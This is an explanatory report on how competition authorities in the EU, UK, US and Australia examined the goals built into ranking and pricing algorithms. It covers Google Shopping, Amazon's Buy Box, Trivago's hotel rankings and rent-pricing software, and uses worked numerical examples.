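# What competition regulators learned about forcing changes to deployed ranking and pricing objectives

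## How ranking and pricing systems encode a goal

A ranking system orders items for a user, such as web pages for a search query, offers for a product or flights for a route. A pricing system proposes or sets prices, such as those of hotel rooms, airline seats or rental flats. The firms that run these systems often have a stake in the outcome, because they sell their own products alongside the ones they rank or advise several competitors at once on what to charge. Competition authorities, which enforce the law against cartels and the abuse of market power, have dealt with this conflict of interest since the 1980s, when some US airlines owned the reservation systems that travel agents used to compare flights and ranked their own flights higher.

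Before an authority can change what a ranking or pricing system favours, it has to know where the goal is encoded, and the goal is usually spread across several parts of the system.

### From the query to the screen

A ranking system first selects the items that are eligible to appear and drops the rest, such as spam, sellers with poor records and pages that the firm's policies exclude. For each remaining item it collects signals, which are measured inputs such as price, delivery time, seller rating or how closely a page's words match the query. A scoring rule turns the signals into one number, and the system sorts the items by that number. Display rules then determine how many results the user sees, which of them get a picture or a box at the top, and where the advertisements go. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition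 Act 1998 from Amazon* (2023), Amazon fills its Buy Box, the single offer beside the one-click purchase buttons, in much the same way. It checks which sellers qualify, applies filters and weighted attributes, and selects one winner.

In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a signal and each *w* is its weight, or how much the signal counts. Suppose an independent seller and the platform itself offer the same kettle. Each signal runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and the weights are 0.5 for price, 0.3 for delivery speed and 0.2 for seller rating. The independent offer scores 0.9 on price, 0.6 on delivery and 0.8 on rating, for a total of 0.79. The platform's offer scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, for a total of 0.75, so the independent offer ranks higher.

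The platform could reverse this result by swapping the weights on price and delivery, which gives the independent offer 0.73 and its own 0.77. This is probably the change most people have in mind when they talk about a biased algorithm. The platform could also keep the weights and measure delivery in a way that gives less credit to outside carriers. If the independent seller's delivery signal falls from 0.6 to 0.4, its total falls to 0.73 and it loses. The platform could instead require every seller to use its warehouses, so that the independent offer never gets a score. Or it could let the independent offer win and put its own in a box above the list.

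Complaints about Google Search show how much the eligibility stage can matter. Specialist sexual wellness retailers told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Google's SafeSearch policy, which restricts explicit content, held back their pages but not those of general retailers such as Amazon and Boots that sold the same or similar products. They put their lost sales at up to 20% since October 2021. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) on fair ranking reports these claims without testing them. If the retailers are right, an investigator who read only the ranking weights would have missed the problem.

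The weighted sum is also a simplification. Large search engines and marketplaces use machine-learned models, in which the effect of one signal depends on the values of the others. Engineers choose a target for the model to predict, such as a click, a purchase or a human rater's judgment of relevance, and training sets the weights. The choice of target can therefore also encode the goal.

So is the choice of which changes to keep. Firms try out a proposed change before they launch it, commonly by giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. They may also ask people to judge old and new results side by side. Google's published figures for 2023, which the Competition and Markets Authority cites, are over 800,000 tests, among them more than 15,000 experiments on live traffic and 120,000 side-by-side comparisons. Over 4,500 changes to Search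 came out of them. Whatever measure decides which changes survive acts as a goal in its own right. If a firm kept every change that raised revenue per search, then after a few thousand of them the ranking would favour revenue, though no engineer had ever written revenue into the score. (Google describes its evaluation as rigorous. The counts do not reveal which measures decided the outcome.)

### From data to price

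Pricing software uses data on past sales, current stock and competitors' prices to forecast how many units would sell at each possible price. It then picks the price that does best by some measure, commonly revenue, and recommends it to a manager, who can accept or override it within limits set by the software or the firm's own rules.

Suppose a landlord has 100 flats, and pricing software forecasts that 96 will let at a rent of 1,000 a month, 90 at 1,100 and 78 at 1,200. Monthly revenue would be 96,000, 99,000 and 93,600, so the software recommends 1,100, which would leave ten flats empty. If it were instructed to keep at least 95 flats let, it would recommend 1,000. In this example the goal is explicit in the measure, monthly revenue, and in the constraint, the minimum number of flats let.

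The goal can be much harder to see in the forecast. The figures above assume that other landlords leave their rents unchanged. Suppose instead that the forecast draws on data from a time when rivals tended to follow an increase, leaving tenants nowhere cheaper to go. It now predicts that 93 flats would let at 1,100 and 88 at 1,200, so the system recommends 1,200, for revenue of 105,600. The instruction is still to maximise this landlord's revenue, but the forecast makes a different assumption about how competitors behave. If those competitors use the same software, its recommendations may help make that assumption true.

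Override rules affect how closely the final price follows the recommendation. A manager may be able to reject a recommendation with one click, or may have to write a justification and wait for approval. Software can also accept increases automatically while sending cuts for review. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, concerned both the data the software used and the pressure on managers to accept its recommendations.

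### Stated and effective objectives

A system's stated objective is what the firm says the system is meant to achieve, while its effective objective is what the inputs, weights, filters and display favour in practice. Google states its objective for Search in its Honest Results Policy, where it promises "the most relevant and reliable information" and no special treatment for anyone who has a relationship with it. The Competition and Markets Authority found this too general to be of much use, since outsiders cannot verify how Google's many systems, policies and design decisions put it into effect.

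The goal a ranking system encodes can differ from the one its designers intended. An engineer who scores delivery using the platform's own tracking data may only want reliable numbers, but the choice still puts outside carriers at a disadvantage.

Disclosure only partly reveals a ranking system's objective. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has since imposed a fair ranking duty on Google. According to its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, Google must publish the outcome or objective of a change to a key ranking criterion, but need not publish the proxy signals behind the scores, because website owners who know the signals can game them. The authority also expects the information to be detailed enough for publishers to spot possible discrimination. These two aims seem hard to reconcile fully. A publisher who knows the stated objective of a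 change still has to work out the effective one from what happens to its traffic.

### What an authority has to prove

Competition law is concerned with what a firm does to competitors and customers, and a comparison is often enough to show that. If a platform's own offer ranks above a rival's with the same price, delivery time and rating, the system treats the two unequally, whatever else it is optimising. Regulators therefore mostly don't need to reconstruct a search engine's whole effective objective, which would be a very large task and produce a result that was out of date within weeks.

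In the Google Shopping case, about the prominence Google gave its own price-comparison service, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) accepted that a dominant firm does not, as a general rule, break the law merely by favouring its own products. It upheld the finding against Google because, given the market and the circumstances, the conduct was discriminatory and fell outside normal competition. IRPA's *The Google Shopping case and the favourable treatment by a dominant undertaking* recounts that the European Commission had also established that the conduct was capable of restricting competition and had no objective justification. Because the conduct need only be capable of restricting competition, the authority does not have to prove how much harm followed. In a US price-fixing case, the central question is whether competitors agreed, perhaps by means of the software. What the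 software maximises may be evidence of an agreement, but the government need not produce a full account of it.

Other rules require less proof. Article 6(5) of the European Union's (2022) Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than similar ones from third parties, and an authority applying it does not have to show an effect on competition. The Competition and Markets Authority proposed the British duty on Google with even less proof. It acknowledged that it had seen no direct evidence of unfair ranking decisions and had not audited the algorithms. It relied on Google's importance to businesses, the lack of transparency, and evidence that distrust was already deterring investment.

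This means an authority can win a case without learning what the system optimizes for overall, but it then has to write an order for a system it only partly understands.

### The legal instruments, and what each lets an authority demand

An infringement decision is a formal finding that a firm broke the law, usually with a fine and an order to stop. Regulation 1/2003 sets out the European Commission's powers in EU antitrust cases (European Union, 2009, consolidated text). The Commission can ask for "all necessary information" by simple request or by binding decision. It can inspect premises, copy records and question staff on the spot about facts and documents, though formal interviews need the person's consent. It can fine a firm up to 1% of annual turnover for misleading answers and up to 10% for the infringement itself, and can add daily penalties if the firm does not stop.

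The articles on these powers mention neither algorithms nor tests. "All necessary information" is broad enough to cover much of both, but the European Commission has to frame each request itself and may not know what to ask for. In *EU Antitrust procedural rules*, the Commission acknowledges that digitalisation has tested procedures designed for paper-based investigations. A public consultation on changing those procedures ran from July to October 2025, and a stakeholder workshop followed in December, according to its *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*.

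Commitments are promises that a firm offers to close a case, and that the authority makes binding without a finding of guilt. When the Competition and Markets Authority accepted Amazon's, it explained that it cannot demand commitments or dictate their content, only decide whether the offer is good enough. Its guidance also tells it to refuse commitments where compliance would be difficult to discern, an obvious problem with a ranking algorithm. The Amazon case addressed this with a monitoring trustee, an independent checker whom the authority approves, with a technical expert and access to Amazon's algorithms and databases as far as the job requires. A settlement can therefore give more explicit access to a system than an investigation under the older statutes does, but only for checking the promises and only while they last. If a firm breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up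 to 10% of turnover, while the British authority can go to court for an order or reopen the investigation.

The US consent judgment is similar but requires a judge's approval. The Justice Department cannot impose a remedy in a civil antitrust case itself and has to go to federal court. If it settles, it publishes the proposed terms, the public has 60 days to comment, and the judge decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. The firm normally admits nothing, but a later breach can be contempt of court. During the investigation, the department can issue civil investigative demands for documents, written answers and sworn testimony. These demands mostly produce information the firm already has. Continuing rights to inspect records, interview employees and receive reports usually come from the judgment itself, so its drafting is important.

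Standing duties apply without any prior finding against the firm. The EU added them because it doubted that enforcement after the event would be enough to deal with the largest platforms, a view the Council of the European Union repeats in its account of the DMA. The duties shift the burden of explanation to the platform, which must "ensure and demonstrate" its own compliance under the DMA. The Commission can require access to data, algorithms and information about testing, along with explanations of them. During an inspection it can make the firm explain how its systems work and record the answers. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors to help with monitoring. A firm that refuses a binding request for access to its algorithms or test information risks a fine of up to 1% of worldwide turnover. Breaking the duties themselves can bring a fine of up to 10%, or 20% for a repeat within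 eight years.

The British version is the conduct requirement, a rule written for one firm after the Competition and Markets Authority has designated it as having strategic market status. The authority designated Google for general search in October 2025, and the *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) followed on 17 June. Google must send periodic compliance reports, and the authority's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) sets their form and contents. The Act also lets the authority require a designated firm to carry out a specified demonstration or test. Unlike a request for documents, this can produce evidence that did not already exist.

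Google's fair ranking duty covers the criteria for unpaid results, including those inside its AI-generated answers, and where Google places its own features relative to them. It doesn't cover advertisements or the internal design of features such as the flights box. At Google's request, the Competition and Markets Authority exempted pre-launch experiments that affect only a small part of UK traffic. New features are also exempt for up to six months from the rule that Google must judge its own services by the same criteria as everyone else's. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) summary.

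## What company documents revealed about the goal

Firms leave a written record of why they change a ranking. Engineers write up how a proposed change performed in tests, managers argue by email over whether to launch it, and executives see presentations on which competitors are taking business away. A competition authority's lawyers can read these documents without understanding the algorithm.

The European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both drew on company documents when they investigated Google Search in the early 2010s. Although their staffs spoke regularly and exchanged documents, the agencies reached different outcomes. The FTC closed the part of its case on biased search results in 2013, while the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.

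### The Google Shopping finding

A comparison shopping service lets people compare a product's price across many online sellers, then sends them to a seller's site to buy it. Google brought its own service, Froogle, to Europe in 2004, when several rivals were already established there. It did badly. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the press release on the decision, quotes an internal document from 2006: "Froogle simply doesn't work". The Commission took this as evidence that Google knew its service was performing poorly in the market. (It isn't evidence about Froogle's place in Google's ordinary search results, where Froogle's pages never appeared at all.)

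In January 2008, Google began putting a box of its own product results, with pictures and prices, on its main search page, starting in Germany and the UK. In 2013 it replaced this with a box of paid product adverts, called the Shopping Unit. The Commission had been receiving complaints since 2009. It first tried to settle, and Google offered three sets of commitments, but after hearing from nineteen complainants the Commission decided it could not accept them and went back to seeking an infringement decision.

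That decision is based on comparing two sets of results on the same page. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2021), which decided Google's first challenge, sets out the steps.

The Commission first looked at how Google treated rivals' pages, which could appear only as plain blue links, without pictures or prices, and which certain "adjustment" algorithms tended to push down. The best known of these algorithms, Panda, demoted sites for features such as a lack of original content, which is hard to avoid for a site that gathers other people's offers. The algorithms affected the great majority of the 361 rival services that Google had identified. In five large countries, the rivals' visibility peaked around the end of 2010, dropped suddenly after Panda's launch and never recovered. Even the best-placed rival appeared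 on average on page four of the search results.

The Commission also found that Google's own service shared many of the features that got rivals demoted, but Google did not apply the adjustment algorithms to it. The first version of its results box usually appeared above all the ordinary results or level with the top one, and the aim, according to an internal email, was to "dramatically increase traffic". The later Shopping Unit, when it appeared, was always above the ordinary results.

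The Commission used click experiments, among other evidence, to show that ranking a result higher brings it more traffic. It found that traffic to Google's service had grown 45-fold in the UK and 35-fold in Germany since the conduct began in each country, while some rivals had suffered sudden drops of 85% in the UK and up to 92% in Germany. The drops are probably stronger evidence, since a new feature would presumably have gained some visitors anyway. The Commission also found that rivals could not effectively replace the lost visitors from other sources, and that some might therefore close or stop innovating.

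Google gave its own shopping service an advantage by applying different algorithms to it than to competing services, and by reserving a display format for it. The Commission objected to this unequal treatment, not to Google's relevance criteria as such or to its promotion of useful shopping results.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025), a British ruling in damages claims by Kelkoo, Foundem and other comparison services, examines how far this reasoning goes. The Commission dated the infringement in each country from when Google introduced a box there, even where the demotion algorithms were already running, and found no infringement in countries that had the algorithms but never got a box. The tribunal inferred that the Commission considered promotion and demotion each lawful on its own. But the tribunal found no binding ruling on the point, so the claimants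 may still argue that either one was an abuse on its own.

### Motive in the European courts

Google told the General Court that the Commission was wrong about its motives, and that it had introduced the boxes to improve search results, not to steer traffic to its own service.

The court held that the point could not affect the outcome. An authority may consider a dominant firm's motives, but it need not prove a bad one, and motive alone can neither establish an abuse nor rule one out. The Commission had confirmed at the hearing that it did not rely on any anticompetitive strategy to establish the infringement. The emails helped to explain what Google had done, but the finding of infringement did not depend on them.

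Google's better argument was that its Universal Search system scored the boxes against ordinary results for relevance and displayed them prominently only when they were relevant enough. The General Court of the European Union replied that a rival's result could never appear in such a box, however relevant it was. The court also doubted that Google could have made a proper comparison, because Google said it did not know how rivals ranked their products, and it lacked comparable data on their prices and stock.

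Google also relied on experiment reports in which human raters had judged different results. The court observed that the raters seemed to find the two kinds of result about equally useful. Even a clear preference for the boxes would not have shown that people wanted them to contain only Google's results, or wanted competing services pushed down the page. Google had also acknowledged in an internal document that raters have to guess what the user meant, and that their collective opinion probably differs from that of users at large.

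Another dispute shows that an internal plan may not describe the deployed system. The Commission's decision cites an internal policy from 2009 and 2010 under which Google's box would go to the top whenever a rival comparison service ranked among the first three ordinary results. Google answered that it had never implemented this proposal, and that data on where the boxes had actually appeared contradicted the Commission. The court's reasons for finding discrimination do not depend on the policy. A log of past results can settle whether a policy was implemented in a way that more emails can't, and the Commission did collect 5.2 terabytes of actual search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries.

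In November 2021 the General Court dismissed most of Google's challenge and left the fine intact. It annulled only the finding of harm to competition among general search engines, because the Commission's reasoning on that point was too imprecise.

Google appealed to the Court of Justice, which hears appeals only on points of law and accepts the lower court's findings of fact unless that court distorted them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024), Google argued that the case was really about access to its boxes, so the Commission should have had to meet the stricter test for forcing a firm to share an asset with competitors. The General Court had rejected this argument because Google had actively treated two sets of results differently, which is more than refusing a request. The Court of Justice dismissed the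 appeal on 10 September 2024, making the infringement finding final. In July 2026, according to PPC Land, the Commission fined Google a further €460 million under the Digital Markets Act over its ranking of nine of its own services.

### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

The American investigators had documents that look, if anything, more damaging. In August 2012 Federal Trade Commission staff sent the five commissioners a long memorandum on Google. Every other page became public in 2015 because the agency accidentally released them to the *Wall Street Journal*. Google pointed out that these pages were half of one document by half of the case teams, and that a second staff report existed, according to Trusted Reviews' *FTC Staff report on Google Antitrust investigation*.

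The FTC (2012) memorandum traces Google's interest in specialist search to a fear of losing business. A 2008 presentation called "Online Advertising Challenges: Rise of the Aggregators" warned that British consumers were going straight to MoneySupermarket, a finance comparison site, and that advertisers might follow. Another document called specialist search "of tremendous strategic importance". Without it, people might come to Google only for queries that earn little money.

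Staff concluded that Google displayed its own specialist results as often as it could, partly to give users the right answer and partly to drive traffic to its own services. It did so even when these results reduced revenue from the adverts at the top of the page, because it wanted to keep those searches in the long run.

Google also handled click data differently for its own services. Its former head of search quality testified that if 80% of people clicked the second ordinary result and 10% clicked the first, Google would after a while swap them. Google did not use clicks to position its own boxes because, according to Marissa Mayer, then a senior executive, they would have taken too long to move up the page. Instead, staff said, when a comparison site came up as relevant to a query, Google automatically placed its own product search above it. This is very close to the policy that Google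 later told the General Court it had never implemented. Staff also thought that Google's specialist pages would have ranked poorly if the ordinary system had crawled and indexed them, because nobody had designed them for it.

In experiments with raters, Google compiled a list of comparison shopping sites and demoted them from the top ten results, according to a footnote quoted in MarTech's *FTC Report*. The raters preferred the comparison sites to the merchants' sites that often replaced them. Google then reworked the algorithm at least four times before the feedback turned "slightly positive", according to an NZ Herald opinion piece critical of the company. Internal forecasts put the loss of traffic to rivals at up to 20%.

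Accounts of the footnote differ on whether Google changed its rating criteria. The NZ Herald reports that Google altered its "established rating criteria" as well as its demotion algorithm, while Slate (2015) mentions only changes to the algorithm. Search engineers normally adjust an algorithm until raters like the results. Changing the criteria until the ratings improve would make the test much weaker evidence of quality, unless the new criteria captured something users wanted, such as more variety.

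The order of events suggests that Google chose its targets before it knew whether demoting them would help anyone. But Google changed the design because the raters objected, which is hard to explain if the test was purely for show. Slate also notes that staff did not connect these experiments with the promotion of Google's own boxes.

The FTC staff called Google's favouring of its own services "a close call" and advised against a complaint over it. But they recommended suing over other conduct, including Google's use of reviews copied from sites such as Yelp and its restrictions on software for managing adverts across several search engines.

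The FTC's commissioners unanimously closed the search-bias part of the inquiry on 3 January 2013. Four of the five explained the decision in the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google’s Search Practices* (2013). The fifth agreed with the result but did not join the statement. A key question for the four was whether Google had changed its results primarily to exclude competitors or to improve its product.

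The commissioners decided that Google's goal was mainly to improve results for users. Google had typically tested how its boxes affected the quality of the results, and had moved them down when a high position made things worse for users. Click data suggested that users benefited, and other search engines had adopted similar designs. The commissioners were more guarded about demotion. For shopping queries, Google had pushed all but one or two comparison sites off the first page, so these sites lost significant traffic and were arguably weakened as rivals. But the change had also made room for a wider variety of websites, which the commissioners thought could reasonably count as an improvement. They were unwilling to second-guess a firm's design when it had offered plausible justifications supported by ample evidence.

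The closing letter, FTC (2013), states that closing the investigation is not a determination that no violation occurred. After the leak, *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez, and Commissioners Julie Brill and Maureen Ohlhausen* replied that the memorandum was only a fraction of the record and that all five commissioners had seen no legal basis for action on search. Google's lawyer Lipscomb (2021) argued in *The 2012 FTC staff papers* that the staff papers released by then supported the closure.

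Staff wrote that Google gave its own results prominent positions without comparing their quality with that of rivals' results, while the commissioners praised its careful tests. Both accounts can be true, because Google could have tested whether a page was better with its box than without it, without ever testing whether a competitor's results would have made a better box. Eight years later, the General Court made much the same objection to the rater reports.

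The documents mattered most in Washington, where the legal question was about purpose and the evidence was mixed. The Brussels case centred on unequal treatment, and the burden was on Google to show that its conduct was objectively necessary or brought benefits that outweighed the harm.

### When one change serves two goals

Demoting pages that mostly repeat other pages probably helps users, but it also hurts comparison sites. Google's response to the European decision, *The European Commission decision on online shopping*, said that people usually prefer links straight to a product over links to sites where they have to search again. An email about increasing traffic doesn't refute that, because a team that has built something useful will also want people to use it.

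Public statements are no better guide to which goal came first. In *Beyond the FTC Memorandum*, Edelman compared the emails quoted by staff with Google's public statements on the same subjects and found that the public statements typically emphasised other people's interests. The contrast is a reason to doubt the stated objective, though engineers and press officers write for different readers and both may leave something out.

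Records of decisions in which the two goals conflicted are more useful, because they show which goal the firm chose. The FTC's record includes decisions that went each way. According to the commissioners, Google moved its own box down when a high position made the results worse. But Google didn't use click data when that would have made its boxes move up slowly, as users clicked on them.

In September 2023, the FTC and a group of states sued Amazon, alleging that it crowded its search results with paid adverts, many of them irrelevant to what the shopper had typed. Amazon's staff called such adverts "defects". According to the complaint, the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of them because the advertising revenue exceeded what Amazon lost by making its search worse. The complaint also covers a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie.

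Amazon disputes the case. If the FTC proves that the instruction was given, it will have direct evidence that the company knowingly traded relevance for revenue, stronger than anything in the Google emails. It would still need to show that the instruction affected the live system, for instance with evidence that the share of irrelevant adverts rose afterwards. As of late 2025, the court had scheduled the trial for February 2027.

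## What scoring rules and weights revealed

An authority can also ask a firm for its scoring rule to find out how a live ranking works. The European Commission did this with Amazon's Buy Box, and Australia's competition regulator did it with the hotel comparison site Trivago. In both cases, the weights explained only part of how the ranking worked.

### The contest for the Buy Box

Three kinds of seller compete for the Buy Box. Amazon Retail is the company's own shop. Some outside sellers pay Amazon to store, pack and deliver their goods, a service called Fulfilment by Amazon. Others, called independent sellers here, store and ship their own. The Commission suspected that Amazon favoured the first two groups over the third.

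In *Cases AT.40462* (2022), the decision that closed the investigation, the European Commission reported that between 70% and 90% of sales on Amazon's German and French sites were made directly through the Buy Box. Customers clicked through to the full list of competing offers in fewer than one visit in ten. Amazon said its objective was to show the customer the best offer overall. In 2018, Amazon Retail won the box in at least 80% of the visits where it competed with outside sellers and the page showed a winner, but we can't tell from the win rate alone whether its offers were better.

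The Commission therefore sent Amazon detailed questions about how the selection worked. Because the case ended in commitments, the Commission's conclusions are only preliminary, and Amazon disputes them. The published decision leaves out the weights and the names of most signals, so outsiders can follow the mechanism but can't calculate how often it changed the winner.

### The assumed rating

Before scoring offers, Amazon required independent sellers to meet minimum standards, but Amazon Retail and sellers who used Amazon's fulfilment service qualified by default.

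From 2015 until the spring of 2020, the algorithm's scoring step also gave every offer that Amazon fulfilled 100% on a measure of seller performance. It scored independent sellers by another method, presumably based on their actual records.

Missing data may partly explain this. Customers could rate every other seller on the website, but not Amazon Retail. A formula needs a number for each signal, so somebody has to decide what to enter when there isn't one. Amazon could have used the average for similar sellers, or dropped the signal for everyone. It entered the highest possible score. (Missing ratings don't explain why outside sellers who used Amazon's warehouses got the same perfect score, since customers could rate them.)

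The assumption would normally have been hard to disprove, because customers were not supposed to be able to rate Amazon Retail. But a technical error had let them rate it in thousands of transactions. The European Commission found these ratings, and screenshots from several Amazon sites showed that they were typically between 80% and 100%. In many cases, independent sellers had higher ratings. Amazon's own data for 2017 and 2018 suggested that the offers it fulfilled also fell short of 100% on other performance measures.

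The ratings that customers left because of a software fault were enough to show that Amazon Retail wasn't perfect, but they were not a careful sample and would be a poor basis for deciding how good it was.

### How an input can decide the winner

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a scoring rule uses price, delivery and seller rating, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives each a weight of one third. Amazon and an independent seller offer the same lamp with the same price and delivery time. The independent seller's true rating is 0.95 and Amazon's is 0.90, but the system assumes that Amazon's is 1.00.

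| Offer | Price | Delivery | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent seller | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.850 |
| Amazon, true rating | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.833 |
| Amazon, assumed rating | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.867 |

On true ratings the independent seller wins by 0.017. The assumed rating adds 0.033 to Amazon's score, which is the weight multiplied by the error in the signal:

⅓ × (1.00 − 0.90) ≈ 0.033

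The winner changes because the bonus is larger than the independent seller's lead. Amazon could charge a little more and still win, as long as its price signal stayed above 0.75. Because the system doesn't use Amazon's real rating, the score would still be 0.867 if that rating fell to 0.70, so the assumption would help Amazon more as its performance got worse.

The bias here enters before the formula runs, so an investigator who inspected only the weights would miss it. The formula weighs each signal equally and applies the same weights to both sellers. Feeding in two offers with identical signals under different sellers' names wouldn't reveal the bias either, because they would get identical scores. To find it, the investigator has to trace each signal to its source, check whether the firm measures it the same way for every seller, and compare it with another record of the same thing, although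 in the Amazon case part of that record existed only by accident.

### Delivery and Prime after June 2020

In June 2020 Amazon replaced the old performance measures with ones that track actual performance for every offer, whoever sells or ships it. Roughly six months earlier, the Commission had asked about customer ratings of Amazon Retail. The Commission's decision gives no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether the questions prompted it.

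The Commission was also concerned about how Amazon adjusted one of the signals in the score based on how well a carrier had performed or was likely to perform. The criteria led to larger adjustments for independent sellers than for offers that Amazon fulfilled.

Amazon also adjusted the delivery promise, the estimated arrival date that a shopper sees beside an offer. It changed the date when it saw a risk that the carrier would miss it, for example because of bad weather or heavy demand before a holiday. Amazon told the European Commission that it wanted to show "a fast yet reliable delivery promise" and avoid disappointing customers. That is a reasonable aim, since most people would rather see a later date than have a parcel arrive late. But according to the Commission, independent sellers got larger adjustments under the same conditions, so their offers often showed later dates.

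This kind of bias is harder to establish than a flat rating of 100%, because the adjustments should differ if one carrier is less reliable than another. An investigator has to find two carriers with the same record, working under the same conditions, and check whether Amazon adjusted their dates by the same amount.

Eligibility for Prime, Amazon's subscription programme with fast, free delivery, was also a signal that nearly always raised an offer's score. Amazon Retail and sellers who used Amazon's fulfilment service were eligible by default. Other sellers had to qualify for a separate programme and use an Amazon-approved carrier. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority understood that Prime eligibility helped an offer win whether or not the shopper subscribed to Prime. Shoppers without a subscription did not get free Prime delivery, so for them the signal might have indicated speed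 but not free delivery. The advantage for Prime-eligible offers also gave sellers a reason to buy Amazon's logistics service.

Italy's competition authority went further than the Commission and made a formal finding of abuse. AGCM (2021) found that sellers who used Amazon's fulfilment service were exempt from the strict performance indicators applied to other sellers. Only their offers could carry the Prime label, which made an offer more likely to win the Buy Box. The authority fined Amazon more than €1 billion. In September 2025 an administrative court in Rome upheld the finding but rejected the authority's 50% increase to the basic fine, according to Bird & Bird's *Abuse of dominant position and self-preferencing*. heise online's *Italy* puts the reduced fine at €752.4 million.

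### Payments and the top offer on Trivago

Trivago compares hotel prices from many booking sites. When a user searched for a city, its Australian website listed hotels there and displayed one top offer for each in large green text beside a button. A few other offers appeared next to it in smaller type, and the rest were behind a link. Trivago promised in television advertisements to make it easy to find "the ideal hotel for the best price".

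Booking sites paid Trivago each time a user clicked on one of their offers, whether or not the user booked. These payments were Trivago's main source of revenue. Each site bid the amount it was willing to pay per click. If a bid was below a minimum set by Trivago, the offer did not appear, even if it was the cheapest.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law as well as competition law, sued Trivago in August 2018 under the rules against misleading consumers. It had to show a gap between what Trivago led people to believe and what its website did, which comes close to directly comparing the stated and effective objectives. Under these rules, the ACCC did not have to show that Trivago was dominant or that any rival had suffered.

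The regulator hired a computer scientist, Bajanov, and Trivago hired another, Professor Parkes. They had descriptions of the algorithm and data from Trivago for four Australian cities on three dates in 2017 and 2018. *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia's judgment on liability, sets out what they found.

The experts agreed on how the algorithm worked. It calculated a composite score for each offer, and the offer with the highest score got the top position. The inputs that mattered most were the price of the room, the payment per click and a "priority modifier" that multiplied the payment. None of the inputs described the room or the terms of the booking, such as free breakfast or free cancellation.

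Both experts also agreed on the results. In 66.8% of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest that Trivago had received. The difference was often small. The top offer was the cheapest or within 1% of it in 63.1% of listings, and within 10% in 88.7%. In 95.9% of the cases where a more expensive offer won, its booking site had bid a higher payment than the site with the cheapest offer. The experts accepted that the difference in payments explained these choices better than any other factor. The data included offers that Trivago had filtered out because the booking site bid too little, so users could not have seen some of the cheaper prices on Trivago.

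### Two answers about the same weights

The experts mainly disagreed about how much each input mattered. Bajanov trained a machine-learning model to predict which offers had won, then measured how much each input contributed to the predictions. The payment per click accounted for 52.9% to 59.2%, and the price for about 1% or less. Parkes, who had the actual weights, changed the inputs one at a time and observed how often the winner changed. By his method, price mattered most, at 45.5% to 60.0%, followed by the payment, at 33.8% to 44.8%.

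A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both could be right. Suppose price has a weight of 0.7 and the payment 0.3, and three booking sites offer the same room.

| Booking site | Price signal | Payment signal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.690 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.780 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.893 |

Site C wins although it is slightly more expensive and price has more than twice the weight. The prices are so close that the payments determine the outcome, which is the pattern Bajanov's model picked up. But if C raised its price until its price signal fell to 0.50, its score would drop to 0.620 and it would come last. Parkes measured this kind of effect. He compared it to renting a flat in his own neighbourhood, where rents are about the same because nobody will visit a flat that costs much more. A model of which flats people choose there would show an effect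 of daylight but not of rent.

The judge declined to choose between the methods because Bajanov's explained the outcomes on the three dates, while Parkes's predicted what would happen if the bids or prices changed. Even on Trivago's expert evidence, the payment was the second most important factor and a very significant one.

The first question is probably more useful to a regulator in a case about what users saw, while the second would be more useful for predicting what a new rule would do. A regulator can't answer either from the weights alone, because a weight's effect also depends on how much the offers differ.

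### The defence that payments reflected quality

Trivago also argued that a high payment was a sign of a good offer. A booking site will bid more for a click if it expects the user to book, and users are more likely to book when the terms are attractive. The algorithm might therefore account for free cancellation or breakfast without measuring either.

Parkes tested this on three days in 2019 by comparing top offers with the cheapest offers displayed for the same hotels. The samples were small (27, 28 and 30 listings). The two offers differed in something other than price in 87% of the pairs, and the statistically significant differences favoured the top offer.

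The Federal Court of Australia accepted that the results were significant but did not accept the explanation. Neither expert knew how booking sites decided what to bid, and a site might bid more for reasons unrelated to the room. Parkes had not put a value on the extras, so his results could not show whether they were worth the higher price. He also had not included the offers that Trivago filtered out. Data on how booking sites set their bids might have supported the argument, but the evidence in court did not.

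As with Amazon's assumed rating, knowing the formula for Trivago's priority modifier was not enough without knowing where one of its inputs came from. The modifier depended heavily on a "landing page score", which Trivago had described as a measure of how well a booking site's own web page worked for users. Neither expert had been able to analyse how Trivago calculated that score, and Trivago called none of its employees to explain it. The judge refused to assume that the score worked as described. Even if it did, it measured the quality of a website and not of a hotel offer.

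### The appeal

Trivago appealed, arguing among other things that Bajanov's model was irrelevant because it was based only on outcomes and not on the algorithm's source code. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), finding that Trivago had given no convincing reason why a court could not draw inferences about an algorithm from its outputs. They also noted that Trivago knew best how its algorithm worked, yet had not given even its own expert all the information he needed to analyse it fully.

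They also rejected the argument that the regulator had to prove that payments were the main factor in the ranking. It was enough that the algorithm gave payments significant weight, and the breaches the trial judge had found did not depend on payments being the main factor.

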